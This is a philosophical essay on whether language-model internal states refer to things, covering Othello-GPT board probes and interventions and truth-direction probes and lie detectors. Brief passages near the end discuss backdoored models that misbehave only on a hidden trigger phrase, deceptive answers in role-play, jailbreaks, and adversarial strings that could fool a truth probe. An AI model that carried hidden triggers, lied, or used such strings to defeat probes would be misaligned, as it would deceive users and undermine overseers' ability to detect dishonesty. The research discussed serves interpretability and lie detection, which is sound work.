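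An image model in another laboratory has no effect on A, so the match in structure doesn't provide a route by which dogs could cause A. It does help explain why a simple projection from an image model can be enough to connect a camera. The language model's states were already arranged in a way that suited pictures, even though it had never received one. Dogs would therefore cause A if engineers added the right projection. How much this tells us about A as it is now depends on how much of the link between dogs and A would come from the projection rather than from the language model's existing structure. If engineers could as easily build a projection that made cats cause A while leaving everything else in place, the fact that dogs could be made to cause A would mean little. The match suggests that the cat projection would be harder to build.

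### Models that take images

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that an objection based on the lack of senses doesn't apply to every model, since some, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, process images together with text. The text-only case fits models like GPT-3 much better. If Rosa sends GPT-4o a photograph of the dog by the pond, the dog affects the model through a camera, and she doesn't need to describe it.

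A model that takes images and text can still learn what pictures leave out, such as the smell of a wet dog or the weight of one asleep on someone's feet, only from text. Images also bring back the sensory-projection problem in its original form, since the model's state might refer to a pattern of pixels rather than to dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model needs the right history of learning before its states can represent more than such patterns, so images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Cojocariu agrees that adding a camera would not be enough, but he thinks reference requires a series of encounters that matter to the organism.

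Coelho Mollo and Millière support their view with an imaginary implant, the *sensorigraph*, which records everything that millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. Engineers train a model to predict how the recordings continue. The model has far richer data than any text could provide, and its symbol for dogs is closely tied to recorded sights and sounds. But it has learned only from records of other people's contact with dogs. If a text model can't refer to dogs because it has had no contact with them itself, this model shouldn't be able to either.

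More recent models that control robots are different. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images, language and records of the robot's position and movements. This training can favour internal states because they help the robot act successfully. Suppose a robot must carry a tray past a sleeping dog. It has to avoid the dog itself, and if it trips over the dog, it fails even if it described the dog correctly.

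## Board positions in a model trained on Othello moves

Given the rules of a board game, a list of moves fixes the position on the board. A sentence about a dog does not fix the facts about any dog in this way, because people can write about dogs when no dog is around. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the link between moves and positions to study what a network represents when it has learned only from lists of moves.

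Two players play Othello with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game begins with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, and no disc ever leaves the board.

Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and it never received the rules or a picture of the board. When they gave it the beginning of a new game, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because another version, trained without any games that began with a particular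 one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

### Reading the board from the activations

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, while the network is left unchanged. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer. A nonlinear probe, itself a two-layer network, was wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the model's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26.2 per cent on an untrained copy of the model. A powerful probe might compute the position itself from traces of the moves, but if this kind could, it should have done better on the untrained copy.

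Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board. They trained a linear probe to identify whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, and it classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. A linear probe trained to identify discs as black or white was correct for about 75 per cent.

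Ordinary games separate a disc's color from its ownership. A black disc on E6 belongs to the player to move on Black's turn and to the opponent on White's. However, the activations carry information about both properties, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out one from the other. The amount of information therefore doesn't settle which property a state stands for. The linear probe's success suggests that the state stands for ownership, because later layers can use a property more easily if they can extract it by simple addition.

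Let E be the pattern of activation that this probe reads as the player to move having a disc on E6.

### Changing a square by hand

A probe can find information that a network never uses. To test whether Othello-GPT used the board information, Li and colleagues made *interventions* on its activations. They gave the model part of a game and adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe reported a different colour on one square. They repeated this at each later layer and let the model finish its computation. They then compared the N legal moves in the changed position with the model's top N predictions. They counted each illegal move in the predictions and each legal move missing from them as an error.

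One set of 1,000 tests used positions that can occur in legal play, and another 1,000 used positions that can't. For example, changing one black disc to white after Black's first move gives three black discs and two white ones. No legal game can reach this position, because the board holds five discs only after the first move, which always leaves four black and one white.

Nanda and colleagues obtained similar results more simply, by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. The vector pointed in the direction that their linear probe associated with the square's new state. They could also make an occupied square read as empty.

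| Intervention | Average errors without it | Average errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable positions | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, emptying a square | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The middle column compares the model's original predictions with the legal moves in the changed position. In all four experiments, the interventions removed nearly all the errors and worked at least as well for unreachable positions as for reachable ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from the linear interventions that the board state represented in the model causally determines its outputs.

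### The position or a summary of the moves

Even if E affects the model's predictions, it could stand either for a disc on E6 or for a fact about the list of moves, namely that the moves so far are of the sort that leaves the player whose turn it is with a disc on E6. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the case for the board with a story. You are playing Othello, something keeps calling out squares that are nearly always legal next moves, and you then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. The natural conclusion is that the caller is keeping track of the board, but the calls and the grid would be the same if the seeds were a record of the moves, arranged to make the next legal ones easy to find.

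Legal play can't separate the two readings. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, the list and the rules determine a unique position at each step, so

P(position | list) = 1.

The disc is on E6 exactly when the list of moves is of the right sort. This is mathematically true, so it holds in every possible legal game, including those played under other laws of nature. Extending the domain from actual history to everything metaphysically possible therefore makes no difference, as long as the domain contains only legal games.

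The readings can come apart only in other kinds of situation:

| Situation | Do the list and the position come apart? | Can it affect the model through its input? |
|---|---|---|
| One legal game | No | Yes |
| Two legal games that reach the same position by different moves | The lists differ and the position does not | Yes |
| A list that contains an illegal move | The rules assign no position | Yes |
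| Discs that someone lays out by hand in an unreachable position | Yes, since no legal list leads there | No |

The second row rules out E standing for one exact list, because many lists put a disc on E6, but it doesn't rule out E standing for the class of all such lists. The third row shows that what is practically reachable for the model goes beyond legal play, since anyone could enter an illegal list. But illegal lists don't help decide between the readings, because the rules don't determine where the discs would be.

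It is also unclear which square each of the model's states concerns. A computer program generated the random games, and no player put a disc on a physical board. The program had to track each position to determine which moves were legal, so a record of the position was among the causes of every list. But the token for A4 names that square only by convention. Another program could rotate all the names by 180 degrees, so that the same token named H5. Othello's rules and starting position are the same after this rotation, so random play would produce the same lists with the same probabilities. A model trained on them could have the same weights as Othello-GPT.

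This is a small version of Twin Earth. If every program that could have produced the lists counts, the state for A4 refers to A4 or H5. If only the program that did produce them counts, the state refers only to A4. A theorist who thinks the model represents particular squares must therefore rely on actual history, or on what people meant by the tokens.

### Positions that no game can reach

Positions that no legal sequence of moves can reach seem to help distinguish whether the model's states represent the board or summarise the moves. Three black discs and two white ones can be laid out on a table, so the states could represent that arrangement. But no legal sequence of moves leads to it, so the states would have no such sequence to summarise. The model's predictions fitted the unreachable positions, which appears to favour the board reading.

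The experiment excludes one kind of summary. If the model had a single state for each whole position it could encounter in a game, no combination of its states would correspond to an unreachable position. But the model could have a separate summary for each square. Some legal lists of moves end with a disc on E6 for the player whose turn it is, and some end with a disc on F5 for the opponent, even if no legal list does both in the position at hand. An intervention would then combine summaries that never occur together, much as Sam's symbol for unicorns might combine symbols for horses and horns. The legal moves depend only on the contents of the squares, so a model with 64 separate summaries would make the same predictions as one with 64 separate representations of discs.

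Emptying a square shows the same thing. In a legal game, a square outside the centre is empty exactly when nobody has played on it. Nanda and colleagues compared their probe's direction for "empty" with what the first layer writes when a move has been played on that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. So the model's state for "empty" is close to a state for "not played". If researchers set this state for a square in the list of moves, the predictions change as they should whether the state means "empty" or "not played".

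Unreachable positions might still belong in the domain that fixes what E refers to. Discs on a table in such a position are nomically possible, but like the dog in front of a text-only model, they can't cause E, because the model's only input channel takes lists of moves. In the experiment, the researchers' intervention causes E, just as an electrode could cause Nell's symbol for dogs. If interventions counted among the causes that fix content, E would apply to interventions too, and it would not be false when researchers produced it while an opponent's disc was on E6.

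A theorist who relies on a symbol's causes should therefore leave these positions out of the domain. They are still good evidence about the mechanism, since they show that the predictions depend on the squares separately. They also matter if content depends partly on how a system uses a state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out three conditions for a state to represent a property in a task: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent. The interventions are evidence about the second condition because they show what later layers do with E. Even then, E need not refer to the unreachable positions. They help establish a use that E presumably also has in ordinary games.

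### Activations that no input would produce

That last step assumes that the model works the same way after an intervention as it does in an ordinary game. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They tested three common intervention methods on language models, and all three produced activations outside the models' natural range.

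They divide such departures into harmless and *pernicious* ones. A departure is harmless for most purposes if it has no effect on later layers. It is pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They built a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. To turn a B into an A, they added the average difference between the two classes to its activations, much as Nanda and colleagues did with squares. The network's answer changed to A as expected, but for one of the two B inputs, it changed only because of a unit that never fires on natural inputs. The result seemed to confirm how the network recognises an A, although the intervention worked through a different route.

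The interventions on Othello-GPT could also have worked by an accidental route, but this is unlikely to explain the results. An accidental route can easily give the right answer when there are only two possible answers, but these interventions had to produce the right set of moves out of 60 squares, in case after case. Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations to change the probe's output, not to make the predictions come out right, so an accidental route would have had to produce predictions that fit the rules of the game. Smaller departures are harder to rule out, such as what Grant and colleagues call *dormant* changes, which affect the output only in contexts that nobody has tested.

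Geiger and colleagues offer a more general reply. They use the theory of *causal abstraction*, which defines what it is for a complicated system to carry out a simple procedure. For Othello-GPT, the simple procedure would keep a board, update it after each move and work out the legal moves. The network carries out this procedure if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the procedure:

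τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network and i is an intervention on it, such as changing the activations for E6. H is the simple procedure, ω(i) is the matching change to its board, and τ translates the network's states into the procedure's. The low error counts suggest that this equation approximately holds for Othello-GPT.

The theory limits which interventions have to match. An *interchange intervention* sets part of a network to the value it would have on another input. Researchers could run Othello-GPT on a second game, copy the part of its activations that concerns E6, and insert it into the run on the first game. Every inserted value would then be one that some actual input produces. In the version of the theory that Geiger and colleagues call constructive abstraction, the network's behavior on its inputs constrains the interventions. This restricts tests of mechanisms to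 values that some input could produce.

However, values that are natural separately may not be natural together. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the natural activations for a class fill a circle of radius r. Take one point at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is at a distance of

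√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r,

and so lies outside the circle. Interchange interventions were among the methods that they tested on a language model.

This difficulty is acute for an unreachable position. No legal game produces its whole pattern of activation, so researchers have to assemble the pattern from parts. Copying every activation from another legal game would avoid the problem, but it would only replace one game with another. A test that goes beyond legal play must therefore use combinations of activations that legal play never produces. Grant and colleagues could reduce such departures from natural activations but not remove them. In one artificial task, the distance between natural and altered activations was 0.032 when they selected the intervention only for producing the right outputs, and 0.007 when they selected it instead for resembling natural activations. The interventions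 were 99.7 per cent accurate with the first method and 99.9 per cent with the second.

Causal abstraction also needs a limit on the translation τ. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, who proved in 2025 that without one, and under fairly weak assumptions, every network implements every algorithm that solves its task. The translations this requires are extremely complicated. The linear reading of Othello-GPT is much less open to this objection than the original nonlinear one, because a linear probe can compute little by itself. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe also succeeds on a one-layer version of the model. A single layer leaves little room to work out the position first and then the legal moves, so a readable board does not show that a model goes through those two steps.

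### Causes that the tests miss

Interventions can also miss a real cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one rock at a time would not show that either rock mattered.

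In Othello, a move is legal if it traps discs along any one of eight lines. If it traps discs along two, changing a disc in one of those lines leaves the move legal. Li and colleagues changed squares one at a time to see which ones a prediction depended on. When a move trapped discs along two lines, no single change removed the prediction, although the model may have used both lines.

Mueller also discusses *preemption*, in which a second cause takes over when the first is removed. Othello-GPT shows signs of something similar. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer, and the next layer changed it back because it still received information from the unaltered moves. The change lasted only when they repeated the intervention at later layers. Nanda and colleagues likewise could alter the predictions only by intervening at enough layers. Someone who had tried only one layer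 might have concluded that the model did not use the board.

Mueller's other main point is that dependence does not always pass along a chain, as with the float and the lamp in the water tank. In Othello, a different early move might change the model's state for E6, and changing that state alone might change the model's predictions. But the different move could still leave the predictions unchanged, because it also changes other squares.

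These problems lead researchers to miss real causes, so they do not weaken the evidence from the successful interventions on Othello-GPT. However, they would make a failed intervention poor evidence that a state lacks a certain content. Mueller recommends activating a component where it is normally inactive as well as removing it where it is active, and testing components in combination. He wrote mainly about searches for the components behind a behaviour, and he says it is not immediately clear how his criticisms apply to methods that use a trained classifier to alter activations, as Li and colleagues did.

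### Many local rules

Working out the board and then deriving the legal moves from it may be only part of what the model does. If the model always worked out the board first, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move the order was sometimes reversed, and more often as the game went on. Late in a game few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler method could be enough. Interventions after move 30 still reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the model was still using the board at this stage. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model contains several methods side by side.

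The model may use more than one method to work out the board. Researchers who traced individual neurons in 2024 thought that it combined many local rules, though they could not exclude a more general algorithm alongside them. One neuron, for example, activates when a player has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the states for B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. The rule does not apply elsewhere on the board. It also does not depend on who owned the discs, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it.

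A collection of rules like this can still produce states that represent a board, just as Nell can recognise dogs by a mixture of ears, gait and barking, but it brings back the disjunction problem. Suppose the rules make E occur in some rare position where the opponent has the disc on E6, and later layers do not correct this. This could be a mistake, or E could stand for *a disc of the player's own on E6, or that rare position*. Because the rare position can occur in legal play, a theorist who counts everything within reach has to include it, as she had to include the fox at dusk.

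Geiger and colleagues face the same choice, because a network that almost carries out a simple algorithm always carries out a more complicated one exactly, with the mistakes built in. They suggest preferring the simple algorithm if it explains more, for example because it predicts better or because training would correct the mistakes. On that view, E can misrepresent the board only because we have reason to describe the model by a rule it does not follow perfectly.

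### New tasks and new rules

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models rely on the board when they learn something new. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to each position and fine-tuned a model on a small sample of games with these labels. They then looked at its predictions for other games, and repeated this with many different sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should do well on two measures:

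R-IB = P(same prediction | same position),

D-IB = P(different predictions | different positions).

They used both measures because a model that gave the same answer to everything would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

Models trained on Othello had only a weak tendency to generalise by board position. Instead, they tended to treat games alike if the same next moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces between the bodies, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

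This suggests that a model's states could instead be about the set of legal next moves. Ordinary games can separate this set from the position, because different positions can allow the same moves. The original probes recovered the individual squares, so Othello-GPT's activations carry more information than the legal moves alone. Vafa and colleagues reply that a probe can recover many different properties from the same activations and can't show which of them a model uses. The interventions partly answer this, but only for the task on which the model was trained. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the new test measures what a model readily learns next, not what E does now. Geiger and colleagues think that good explanations should predict this kind of learning too, and by that standard the result is evidence that the models don't carry a board from task to task.

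*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) is more favourable to the idea that the model represents the board. It used 132,588 championship games and nearly 24 million artificial ones, and argues that its results support the view that language models can learn the structure of the game instead of only memorising patterns. Part of the disagreement is about what a *world model* is. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines it as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. Both a summary of the moves and a representation of the board would satisfy this definition, since either is enough to work out where the discs are.

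*MetaOthello* also describes a way to separate the position from the moves using games that people can play and enter into the model, instead of unreachable positions. Its experiments vary the rules for updating the board, so the same list of moves leads to different positions. If a state changes with the rules while the list stays the same, the state can't be a summary of the list alone. But the model needs some clue about which rules apply, and the list and the clue together again determine the position. Someone who thinks the state summarises the moves could then say that it summarises both the list and the clue.

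## Probes for truth and the statements used to test them

The rules of Othello determine the position after any legal sequence of moves, so researchers can train a probe on millions of sequences without mislabelling a square. No such rules determine whether a sentence is true, so researchers looking for a state that represents truth in a language model have to start with sentences they are sure are true, and most of those are also widely accepted and often repeated.

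Suppose an activation pattern J occurs when a model processes "Tripoli is a city in Libya" but not when it processes "Rome is the name of a country". J might mean that the statement is true, that people commonly assert it, that the text is likely, or that the statement is true and has a particular form, such as containing no "not". All four meanings fit both sentences, so a theorist has to decide which other sentences count in fixing what J means.

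There is some reason to expect a state like J, because a model predicts text better if it can tell true statements from false ones, as Azaria and Mitchell (2023) point out in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. For example, a text that mentions the claim that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to correct it, while a text that says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to turn to the other planets.

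### The first probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they built true statements from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting the entry from another row. They trained a small neural network on five topics to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations, then tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71 per cent for OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent for LLAMA2-7b, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

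They also compared the probe with the probability that OPT-6.7b gave each whole sentence. That probability was about 18,000 times higher for "The Earth is flat" than for "The world is round and rotates", because long sentences and rare words lower it. The probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62, where 1 means true. So J does not simply measure how probable a sentence is.

The probe could still be measuring how plausible a statement is. When Azaria and Mitchell tested it on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had generated, its accuracy fell to between 56 and 64 per cent, depending on the layer. It classified about 70 per cent of the statements as true, while human judges judged only 49 per cent true. Azaria and Mitchell thought this might hint that any plausible sentence is classified as true.

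Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 81–83 per cent on scientific facts but only 37–41 per cent on their negations. For statements about companies, it fell from 72–77 per cent to 43–56 per cent. They then retrained the probes on all the original statements, including those whose negations they would test, and on negations from the other topic. This raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60 per cent.

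A probe that ignored "not" would have been about 18 per cent accurate on the negated facts, since it would have been wrong on the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The actual accuracies lie between that and guessing, so they fit neither a probe that tracks truth nor one that tracks whether a statement would be true without the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training data. Their candidates included "true and easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community".

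More varied training data would exclude some of these. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it could exclude all of them, because researchers can use only statements they can label with confidence. "France is hexagonal" is too vague to label, and "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase" is too contentious. The researchers' knowledge limits the domain here, since the model can receive any of these sentences.

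Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. They trained a probe to give a statement and its negation two numbers that add up to about 1, as probabilities should, and penalised it for giving 0.5 to both. On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At two of the three layers they tried, the probe had mainly learned which sentences contained a negation. The requirement is also too weak in principle. For a statement x and any property P,

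Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1,

so "true and commonly believed" satisfies it as well as "true" does.

### A direction that holds across negation

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had more success with a linear probe. When they trained it on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic, it also worked on other topics. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why both kinds of statement are needed. They approximate the activation for a statement about topic i as

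a ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

With affirmative statements alone, nobody can separate the two vectors, because true and false statements differ along t_G + t_P. Negated ones differ along t_G − t_P. If a probe reads along the first direction, the signal it gets from negated statements is proportional to

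(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The signal is zero if the vectors are equally long. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false statements above true ones, which helps explain how a probe can do worse than guessing.

After training on affirmative and negated statements, Bürger and colleagues' probe was right about 94 per cent of the time on topics it had not been trained on, and only a few points less often on German translations. It did equally well on 104 clear lies and honest replies from role-play, such as an estate agent's answer to a buyer who asks about pests in a house with hidden termites. "True, in affirmative sentences" therefore describes the general direction poorly, although Bürger and colleagues could not rule out that other types of sentence might reveal further directions.

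Later tests show that the result also depends on the layer probed and the form of the conversation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe trained on affirmative statements labels almost all negated ones wrongly in layers 4 to 10 but generalizes well to them in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that how well a probe generalizes depends more on the language model than on the probe. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions generalize well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved the results considerably. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests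 truth representations on inputs that are less and less like the training data, and according to its subtitle they "rely on superficial resemblance".

### Setting truth against its rivals

A probe's high accuracy on a new topic is little evidence that it detects truth rather than something that nearly always agrees with truth there, such as what people commonly assert. If the two disagree on a fraction d of the test statements, the probe's accuracy in detecting one can differ from its accuracy in detecting the other by at most d. For example, if they disagree on 2 per cent of statements, a probe that is 94 per cent accurate about truth is at least 92 per cent accurate about what people commonly assert.

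von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, therefore built test sets in which truth and a rival pull in opposite directions. In one, the model first sees questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which makes a false answer the likelier text. In another, the instructions describe a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In a third, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction about brackets, while the false one, "[11]", follows it.

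They scored probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Truth against likely text | Truth against a character's belief | Truth against following instructions |
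|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain true and false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Trained on the same statements in chat form | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first three probes rank true answers first even when those answers are less likely, so they do not track likely text. But they nearly always rank an obedient false answer above a disobedient true one, so they could be detecting obedience as much as truth. The new probe passed all three tests, which none of the earlier probes in the study did. Von Klinski and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because the probe's training data included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly.

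They also collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as a normal assistant and some while playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When both the true and the false answer followed the instructions to play the character, the new probe still scored 0.976 on Llama, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.328. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the character answers. Some further property must be causing its errors there, and von Klinski and colleagues expect many more such properties, some of which could cause errors in their own probe.

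The experimenters define a lie as a statement that contradicts the assistant's usual answer, so they kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly. This suits their purpose, but it means the true answer to every question is also the assistant's usual answer, so these experiments do not separate the two. The usual answer probably reflects what people commonly assert.

Arithmetic could help because it supplies true statements that quite possibly nobody has ever asserted, such as "48,317 + 25,906 = 74,223". If J occurred with new sums like this one and not with slightly wrong ones, that would count against "commonly asserted". It would not exclude "what anyone who checked would accept", because for ordinary facts it is hard to find a statement that a researcher could label true or false and on which this differs from truth.

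### What survives on each set of statements

The sets of statements that a theorist might count give different results even for the best of these probes.

| Statements that count | Contents that survive |
|---|---|
| Those like the training statements | All four, if "likely text" means plausible text and not the raw probability of a sentence |
| Those that users could plausibly type | "True" and "commonly asserted". "Likely text" fails for the probes that pass the test against it. "True, in sentences of this form" fails for affirmative sentences but survives for wider forms, such as short conversations, until someone tests others |
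| Any string of tokens | Perhaps none of the four, if some strings would cause J along with a false statement or with no statement at all |

The last row includes an enormous number of strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of just twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, neither true nor false, but the model would still compute activations for any of them, and a probe would still produce a score. If some gibberish causes J, and every cause counts toward what J means, then J means *true statement or gibberish of this sort*. This is the disjunction problem again, with gibberish in place of the fox at dusk.

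### Strings that someone has to search for

Suppose a meaningless string causes J whenever it follows a false statement. Rosa, who types about dogs in the park, will never send it. If Victor looks for such a string and finds it, he can send it whenever he likes. Both of them send messages to the same model through the same input channel, so whether the string is practically reachable depends on who is typing.

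In Ivy's case, reach depended on buses, money and helpful adults. Rosa has the equipment to type the string, since it uses the same keys as her other messages, but she doesn't know which keys to press. She *could* send it in the sense that her keyboard allows it, but a theorist who says she could not is right that she won't.

Victor could also post the string on a forum, where Rosa could copy it, and it would then enter the domain of ordinary use. If J means whatever ordinary users could use to trigger it, his post would change what J means in every copy of the model, including copies nobody is using. The same problem arose for the grandfather's symbol for water when engineers finished their ship.

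Counting only causes that arrive through an input channel would exclude electrodes but not Victor's string, which arrives through the same channel as all other input. Fodor's test may not exclude the string either, because the string, like an electrode, could keep producing J after the model had lost its response to true statements.

Some inputs rarely come up in ordinary use because a model's trainers have hidden them. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models that other researchers trained to misbehave only when a specific trigger phrase is present. The trainers know the phrase, but a user would almost never enter it by accident. Smith and Chughtai ask whether such a model is deceiving strategically or only has a conditioned reflex, and whether a detector that works on it should also work on a future system that deceives of its own accord.

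### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim more about a model than their methods can support. They sort claims by the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence for one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Their own example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the levels apply equally well to truth:

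1. *Association.* A probe can show that truth is decodable from a layer's activations on a certain range of statements. It cannot show that the model represents truth there.
2. *Intervention.* Changing J and watching the output can show that J affects what the model does under the conditions tested. It cannot show that J is the model's only mechanism for handling truth, or that the effect will hold for other inputs.
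3. *Counterfactual.* For one particular answer, a researcher may ask whether the model would have answered differently if J had been absent. This requires assumptions about what else stays the same, and a result for one input does not automatically extend to others.

Joshi and colleagues say that a successful intervention on refusal does not justify a claim about novel *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that people devise to get round a model's refusals. Similarly, an intervention on J that works with a thousand ordinary statements is no evidence about what will happen when the model receives Victor's string.

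They also ask which hypotheses the evidence does not rule out, and call these an *equivalence class*. Their example is two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking or weighing. Similarly, the four possible contents of J form an equivalence class when the test uses only plain encyclopaedic statements, and adding negations or role-play can split that class.

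Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models to see how common the problem is. The wording of about half the claims could suggest more than the method supports, for instance when a paper that used only a probe reports that a layer "encodes" a property. They call this a pilot study and attribute the problem to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

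Their argument concerns what researchers can know, whereas a causal theorist's domain is supposed to determine what J means. A researcher who has tested J only on plain statements can say that it has one of the four contents but that she does not yet know which. A theorist who holds that only plain statements belong to the domain cannot say this, because on her view no further fact about what causes J could determine which content it has. If two contents have the same instances throughout the domain, she needs something other than causes, such as a function, to choose between them.

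### Information, use and error

Geiger and colleagues take their three conditions on representation (information, use and possible error) from Harding (2023), *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The probes show that activations carry information about truth, but activations also carry information about what is commonly asserted, so the first condition does not determine which of the two they represent. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why carrying information is not enough by imagining a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The nephew's forecasts are accurate and based entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle follows his own advice when he buys shares. A probe may likewise extract accurate information that the model does not use.

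*Use and usability* (2026) suggests that a state in one brain area should not count as a representation if it cannot influence the rest of the system, however well an outside observer could decode it. There is less evidence about whether language models use their internal representations of truth than there is about use in the Othello case. Marks and Tegmark report causal evidence as well as probing results, but Bürger and colleagues left interventions on their two directions to later work.

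Evidence about use might also favour an unexpected content. A model continuing a flat-earther's speech can better predict his next sentence if it knows what he accepts, whether or not it is true. Much of the text models learn from is people saying what they believe, so J's function might be to track what the current speaker takes to be true. Chatbots' later training rewards true answers, which supports the view that J tracks truth itself. The score of 0.621 for plain statements against a character's belief is compatible with both possibilities, and because it comes from a probe, it doesn't show how the model uses J.

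Harding's third condition is that representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation should explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions very like her first two but leaves out the third, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything without the rest of the system. Leaving it out may be right when the question is whether a state represents anything at all, but a theorist who wants to say *what* J represents needs to be able to say that J is sometimes wrong. If every string that could cause J helps to fix its content, then J is true of Victor's string because that string can cause it.

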